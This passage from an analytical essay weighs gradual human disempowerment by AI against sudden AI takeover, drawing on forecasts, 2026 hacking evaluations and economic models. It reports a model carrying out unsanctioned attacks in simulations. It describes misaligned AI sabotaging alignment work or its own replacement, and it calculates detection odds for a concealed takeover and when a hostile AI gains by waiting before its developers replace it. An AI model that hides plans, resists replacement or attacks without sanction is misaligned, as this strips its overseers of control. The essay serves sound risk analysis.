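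In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and argues that it would be unwise to expect today's property rights to survive superintelligence. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on them to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. This is a good reply to people who assume that superintelligence will arrive and that their pensions will stay secure, but it doesn't apply to AI that can merely do a clerk's job for less money.

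Another reply was that machine income might be as hard to tax as corporate income is now, because an AI-run business could blur the line between pay, investment and consumption. To reduce the need for yearly taxes, Davidson suggests that the state give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the interest. That would be much harder to undo than a monthly payment, but a later government could still repeal the law.

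### Whether a small elite would keep power

Davidson can't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if their AI were aligned. They are few and deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI could warn them in advance. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment was solved is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

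If Davidson is right, a few people will keep control while nearly everyone else loses it. He accepts that this could happen without anyone setting out to seize power. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that a slow catastrophe becomes more likely when powerful people have less reason to care about everybody else.

Kulveit doubts that even the elite would be safe, citing the British monarchy. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or where it goes. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the institution in the same way, so that ministers end up approving whatever it recommends. If the AI served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both officials and citizens would fight that.

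One reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed after trying to overrule their assemblies, and James II lost his throne. The reader took the analogy to suggest a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others. This objection fits the seventeenth century better than later British history. No British monarch has refused to approve a bill passed by Parliament since 1708, and the power to refuse has weakened mostly from disuse, though the earlier executions probably helped.

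One of Kulveit's co-authors gave two reasons why leaders might see the danger and still not stop it. First, they might accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for the next hundred years and handed everything to their AI afterwards. Second, rivals who would all gain from cooperating can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Neither reason depends on how capable AI is, except that it must be capable enough for someone to hand it a country.

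### Whether mild misalignment would last

Davidson thinks the slow scenario is most distinctive when AI is slightly misaligned. Badly misaligned AI would seek power, which leads back to a sudden takeover, and well-aligned AI would look after people's interests. He suspects that AI wouldn't stay slightly misaligned for long. During the years that the slow scenario would take, companies could set millions of superintelligent AIs to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these AIs started out decently aligned, each generation could help align the next one better. If they didn't, they might make little progress or deliberately sabotage the work.

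Kulveit thinks his scenario could happen without the middle ground, with AI that does what its developer wants and approves of, and that settles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Davidson replied that with such AI, he would be much less worried about a gradual loss of control than about AI that seeks power.

The co-author's main objection was that safe AI may perform worse. Even if researchers solved alignment, firms could then choose a less safe system because the safe one would lose them business. In his own best case for the scenario, Davidson adds that alignment might become harder as AI becomes more capable, and that companies might devote less and less of their effort to it. He finds this story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

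### What merely competitive AI would change

Nearly all of Davidson's reasons for reassurance depend on AI that is far better than merely competitive: superhuman AI that invests people's money, truthful superintelligent advisers that warn leaders, and millions of superintelligent researchers that solve alignment. The insurer's claims system can do none of this. If AI of that kind takes over much of office work, people could go through the first two stages without any of the help Davidson counts on.

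People can resist handing work to AI much more easily when it saves little money. Suppose a tax office saves 5% by using AI. If voters dislike the results, the government can bring back human staff, many of whom did the job last year, and taxpayers pay about 5% more. If the AI saved 90%, going back would cost ten times as much as keeping it, and few voters would support that.

With weaker AI, then, people would lose Davidson's safeguards but also face much less of the danger they guard against. People would be most at risk in between, when AI was too useful to give up but not yet able or willing to tell them where it was leading. Better advisers might not help much even once they were available. In another reply to Davidson, one of the paper's defenders asked why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today.

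Davidson also thinks people can wait to respond, because the loss would be gradual. They would understand it better once it began, and could use powerful AI to respond. Waiting works only if they can still respond when they decide to, which depends on what might make the loss permanent.

### Lost skills

A council that lets its planners go may find years later that nobody can replace them. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, turns this into a mathematical model. "Capacity" in the model is an institution's ability to question and change what its AI recommends:

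next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if people's skills go unused)

- If the council delegates everything and its planners stop practising, capacity falls by 17% a year. After 15 years, 0.83¹⁵, or about 6%, is left.
- If it delegates half of the decisions and the planners keep practising, capacity falls by 4% a year, and 54% is left after 15 years.

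Once skills fall below a certain threshold, rebuilding them would cost more than the institution is willing to pay. In Sahoo's model, this happens after 15 to 20 years at these rates, 8 to 12 if skills are lost faster and 40 to 50 if they are lost more slowly. Formal procedures for challenging the AI's decisions only delay it. Sahoo recommends protecting budgets for long-term work and reserving some decisions for people, partly so that they keep their skills.

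These dates shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The equation has no term for training new people, so capacity can never rise and any loss is permanent by assumption. The historical check is also weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and never recovered after the financial crisis. That decline had nothing to do with AI. Sahoo also describes the 2007 figure as about 86% of all federal spending, but total federal spending that year was well over $2 trillion.

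Although Sahoo's paper is about a world after AGI, people can lose skills to far simpler systems. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The AI could only examine images. When doctors there worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the clinics adopted it. The study was observational, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

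People can often relearn skills they have lost. In the 2000s, the United States wanted to make more of a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, but found that it had kept few records and that nearly all the experts had left. Recreating the process took years and tens of millions of dollars, but it worked. The government was willing to pay because it had no substitute. If AI did the same job far better, relearning it would look like a waste of money in any given year.

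### Systems that people can't switch off

Dependence doesn't require advanced AI either. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which was not advanced AI, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. As a result, airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The law can also make it harder to shut AI down. Even if most voters want a particular data centre closed, its owner has rights and can go to court.

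People can keep an AI system running while they prepare to replace it. A country whose payments run on AI could spend three years training staff and building a simpler system before switching the AI off. If the AI isn't resisting, dependence by itself only delays its replacement.

The delay could become permanent in at least three ways. The AI might do something no person can, such as balancing a power grid too complicated for human operators. Giving up the AI might put a country so far behind its rivals that no government would dare to do it. Or the AI might resist by hiding what it was doing or sabotaging its replacement. The first two could happen even if the AI is obedient, but they require it to be much better than people at work that people depend on. Resistance requires some of the abilities an AI would need for a sudden takeover.

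### Captured politics

Companies can use profits from AI to influence politics, even if the AI isn't clever. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public opinion. In August 2025, AI investors and executives backed a new American political group, Leading the Future, which started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

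AI can also affect politics through what people read. *Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that recommendation algorithms, which are primitive by today's standards, have already radicalised political debate, changed election results and eroded trust in institutions. Its only citation for this is from 2014, and later experiments have found much less. In 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election didn't noticeably change users' political attitudes. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found a small effect on X, where showing people more or fewer hostile political posts changed how they felt about the other party. Neither experiment could measure the effect of ten years of such feeds on a whole country.

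Political influence that companies buy can be reversed. In 1998 American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion after being sued by state attorneys general, most of whom were elected. The companies had money and lobbyists, but they still depended on courts, officials and customers.

More capable AI could make such a reversal much harder. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) suggests that if persuasive AI were everywhere, people's beliefs might depend almost entirely on which systems they talked to. It also warns that AI could lock in the values of its time, and notes that many people in the 1960s would have seen nothing wrong with values that look indefensible today. People who grew up with such systems might not want to change them.

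A government could also keep control of people who did want change. Cheap AI could identify the organisers of protests and strikes, but the government's control would be much less secure until machines could replace police who might refuse to arrest them.

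## Which abilities arrive first

A government that wants to take decisions back from AI has a much better chance if the AI can't yet defeat it, so the order in which AI acquires its abilities matters. But each ability can be dated either from when a system first has it or from when enough people use such systems to change society.

Displacement may come long after AI has the skills for it, because thousands of firms have to rearrange their work. A takeover might need only one system, or copies of one. Suppose AI that can do most office work appears in 2030 and takes twelve years to spread, while AI that could take over appears in 2036 and would need a year to succeed. The takeover could then happen in 2037, when firms would be little more than halfway through the change. With these delays, displacement would finish first only if the takeover abilities appeared after 2041.

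### Why growth figures may give no warning

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that people could pass the point of no return before the world economy began to grow faster. He was partly answering Christiano, who used economic growth to measure how suddenly AI arrives. In Christiano's "slow takeoff", world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year.

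Kokotajlo starts from the fact that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI. They may require different abilities, and each follows its abilities after a delay of its own. Anyone who expects the two to come together has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. He gives three main reasons why control could go first:

- *Skills.* Winning in politics or war may turn out to be easier for AI than speeding up a whole economy.
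- *Price.* New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction, but nobody would use it to replace clerks.
- *Delay.* Growth requires new products, factories and robots, and established firms are hard to dislodge. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

The AI might not have to govern anyone at first. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, it only persuades the authorities that its safety training worked. They therefore ignore the people asking for more safeguards, and the AI's position improves as time passes.

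He imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Running one copy all year would cost about $88 million, which a government could easily pay. If the price fell five- to tenfold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for older abilities, it would reach $30 an hour in two and a half to three and a half years, and the AI could then compete with an office worker.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, added that productivity growth usually lags behind the technology that causes it. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who describe how technologies such as the steam engine and the computer can cause a dip like the one in the productivity J-curve. GDP may also be a poor measure of technology after the dip. Trammell quotes the researcher Anson Ho as saying that technological development could in principle speed up enormously while real GDP growth hardly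 changed. For example, if AI made software a thousand times cheaper, people might spend so little on it that further improvements would barely raise GDP.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as his historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying on this analogy, and it only partly supports his argument. Cortés had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents. The wider conquest also took two centuries, and people failed to stop it despite having plenty of time to see it coming.

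In comments on the forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, partly because AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could put each version to use before a substantially better one appeared. Another objection is that there are many more ways to be useful than to take over the world. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require AI to do 30% of human tasks, and that an AI able to do so many could plausibly cause a point of no return as well.

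That reply shows that humans could lose control first, which is all he claims. But he compares loss of control with growth, and people could lose a lot of work before growth changed much. If AI did 30% of all work at no cost, output per worker would rise by at most 43%, or about 3.6% a year over ten years, which might at first look like an ordinary boom.

### Three possible orders

Takeover abilities could come first if AI companies automate their own research early while everyone else adopts AI slowly. The automated research would have to produce AI that is good at strategy and concealment, as well as better at research. The newest systems might stay out of the economy because they cost too much, because rival governments keep them secret, or because of regulation. Kokotajlo mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that red tape might stop AI from transforming the economy until it was powerful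 enough to get around it. If takeover abilities came first, people would still run the power stations and know how to do their jobs, so an AI would have to be very capable to beat them.

Displacement could come first if AI becomes broad and cheap but remains weak at strategy. This is plausible because companies can train AI on thousands of invoices and check the answers, whereas a five-year plan gives them one result after five years. However, AI would have to stay weak at strategy for as long as firms took to adopt it. If adoption took twelve years, this would require that nobody build a system that plans well in that time, even though many companies would pay a lot for one.

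The abilities could also arrive together, if both depend on finishing long tasks reliably without help. An AI that runs a six-month project for a company must plan, cope with surprises and recover from its mistakes, and it could use the same skills for a project of its own. But a secret takeover requires more reliability. A company might be happy with an AI that completes 70% of its projects. If an AI is secretly preparing a takeover, and there is a 1% chance each day that somebody notices, it has only a 16% chance of remaining undetected for 180 days. So even if the planning skills arrive together, a takeover may have to wait until AI is better at concealment.

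Even if AI gained the ability to take over at the same time as the ability to do most jobs, firms would need years to adopt it, so a takeover could happen while most people still had their old jobs.

### Hacking and office work in 2026

The evidence of rapid progress is clearer for hacking than for any other ability that would help a takeover. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them.

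AISI then spent five months building a much harder simulated network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

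The network belonged to a fictional research company, and AISI hadn't planted a way in. The models had no login details and had to recover a scrambled version of an administrator's password. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Almost anybody could afford that, so Kokotajlo's argument about price doesn't seem to apply to hacking.

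The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, some Windows protections weren't running, and no human defenders were watching. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

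In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, an outside evaluator, tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved an "Elite" one.

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model at this level could, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, but AISI's results broadly support it.

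AI has changed ordinary firms much less. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that most of the 2,473 small-business owners in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. Of those who used it, 84% said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some. The owners had all taken a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on new technology than most. According to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, the share of working-age Americans using generative AI at work every day rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% in the year to August 2025.

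| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that AI broke into in AISI's tests | Small and weakly defended (April 2026) | Hardened, with no planted route (December 2026) |
| OpenAI's highest hacking rating for one of its models | High (February 2026) | Critical (September 2026) |
| American firms using AI, in the Census survey | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) |
| Small firms using AI, in the Goldman Sachs survey | 77% (2025) | 86% (2026) |

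This gap is hard to quantify. If time horizons double about every four months, they quadruple in eight, while the share of American firms using AI rose by only four percentage points in the same length of time. These figures don't show that ability is growing many times faster than use. A time horizon is measured in hours and has no upper limit, but a share of firms can't exceed 100%, so from 22% it can double only twice more. The horizon is also measured for the best models on mostly technical tasks, while the survey counts every firm that uses AI, however little. Nobody knows how many jobs a fourfold longer horizon would let AI do.

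### Why hacking isn't enough for a takeover

Hacking is only one of the six "superpowers" on Bostrom's list. It is especially easy to practise, because a hacker can usually tell within seconds whether a password works. An AI that tried to win over a general or hide a plan for three years would get much slower and less certain feedback.

After breaking into a network, an AI would have to keep its access while people disconnected machines and restored backups. It would also have to turn that access into lasting power, and unless it was self-sufficient, it would still need people's work. Defenders could use AI to find and fix their weaknesses before an attack.

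Copying itself to other computers would help an AI survive such a response, but this is a separate skill. AISI reported in December 2025 that models' success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in the real world, partly because they struggled to get into new computers and keep access to them, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

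None of these tests measures whether an AI would attack anyone without instructions. AISI studied this separately and found in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web reported that it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This behaviour is worrying, but it is far from a plan to take over.

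Still, hacking could help an AI obtain much of what it lacked. The AI could steal money, computing power or compromising emails, and use them to pay or blackmail people. A superhuman chess player has no comparable way to make up for its other weaknesses.

### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The first order depends on AI improving AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. Their condition is:

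return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They estimate that the first number is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure AI with Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the process to sustain itself, the second must be at least 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. The better algorithms would then raise the index by roughly another point.

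To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI made engineers no more productive at the start of that period. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out at about 9% per point:

4^(1/16) = 1.09

At 9%, one extra point would lead to about 0.6 of a point more, then 0.3, and so on until the effect died out. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

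This conclusion is fragile, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% figure would exceed. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the top of the range METR found in a survey of technical workers, the 9% figure drops to about 4% per point, below both thresholds. They also expect AI's effect on research to grow. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

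Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could get much better at work with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, without improving much at messier work. The result might be AI that is excellent at programming and hacking but can't run a company or carry out a coup. The acceleration might also be brief, because software can only become so efficient. If a program already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed.

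### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because they are about different things.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Experts in a METR study, August 2025 | Effective computing power, which includes better algorithms, grows three times as fast | 20% by 2029 |
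| Superforecasters in the same study | The same | 8% by 2029 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if it arrives by then, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters in the institute's survey | The same | If it arrives before 2100, median 2047 |

The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

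Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario's first major milestone is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. It arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. This is the first order in an extreme form, because research speeds up long before most firms could reorganise. When the scenario came out, the group thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo gave "around 2030" as his rough estimate. In April 2026 his group estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months.

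A superhuman coder in 2030 and AGI in 2050 could both happen, since the first needs one profession's skills and the second needs nearly all of them. The institute's milestone also requires much more ability than displacing workers does. The appliance maker's translator lost her work to a system that was no better than good professionals at anything, including translation. None of these forecasts covers whether AI will be cheaper than people once the cost of checking its work is included, or whether it could deceive its developers for a year, so we can't learn much from them about which route opens first.

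### How partial displacement affects a takeover

A takeover could become easier if AI has already displaced many people. An AI that pays a city's suppliers and runs its power grid doesn't have to hack into the payment system or the grid. Its earnings may have paid for more chips and robots, and the accountants who would have noticed odd payments may no longer work there.

This could give a hostile AI a reason to wait. Suppose it has a 20% chance of taking over today, and would have a 60% chance in five years because people will have given it more control. If there is a 10% chance each year that its developers replace it, it has a 59% chance of lasting five years. Waiting then gives it an overall chance of about 35%, which is better than acting today. If the chance of replacement is 50% each year, waiting gives it an overall chance of only about 2%, so it does better by acting today. AI companies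 now replace their leading models within months, which makes waiting less worthwhile unless the new model has the same aims as the old one.

Partial displacement could also prompt people to prevent a takeover. People who lose their jobs have a reason to vote for limits on AI, and governments could learn from early accidents what to guard against. Local opposition in the United States helped cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues note. If progress depends on ever more computing power, such opposition could slow AI research as well as adoption.

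Governments may respond faster to AI-assisted attacks than to unemployment. After such attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry, the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the world had reached a "tipping point". He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 next year, and hopes for a global agreement, according to The Jakarta Post.

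A cap on the computing power that companies may use to train AI could delay both takeover and displacement, while a law that reserves jobs in banks and hospitals for people would mainly delay displacement. If AI companies kept automating their own research under such a law, AI might become capable of takeover while the rest of the economy still looked normal, and voters might see little reason to worry. But the law would also keep people in jobs from which they could resist a takeover, so an AI would need to be more capable to succeed.
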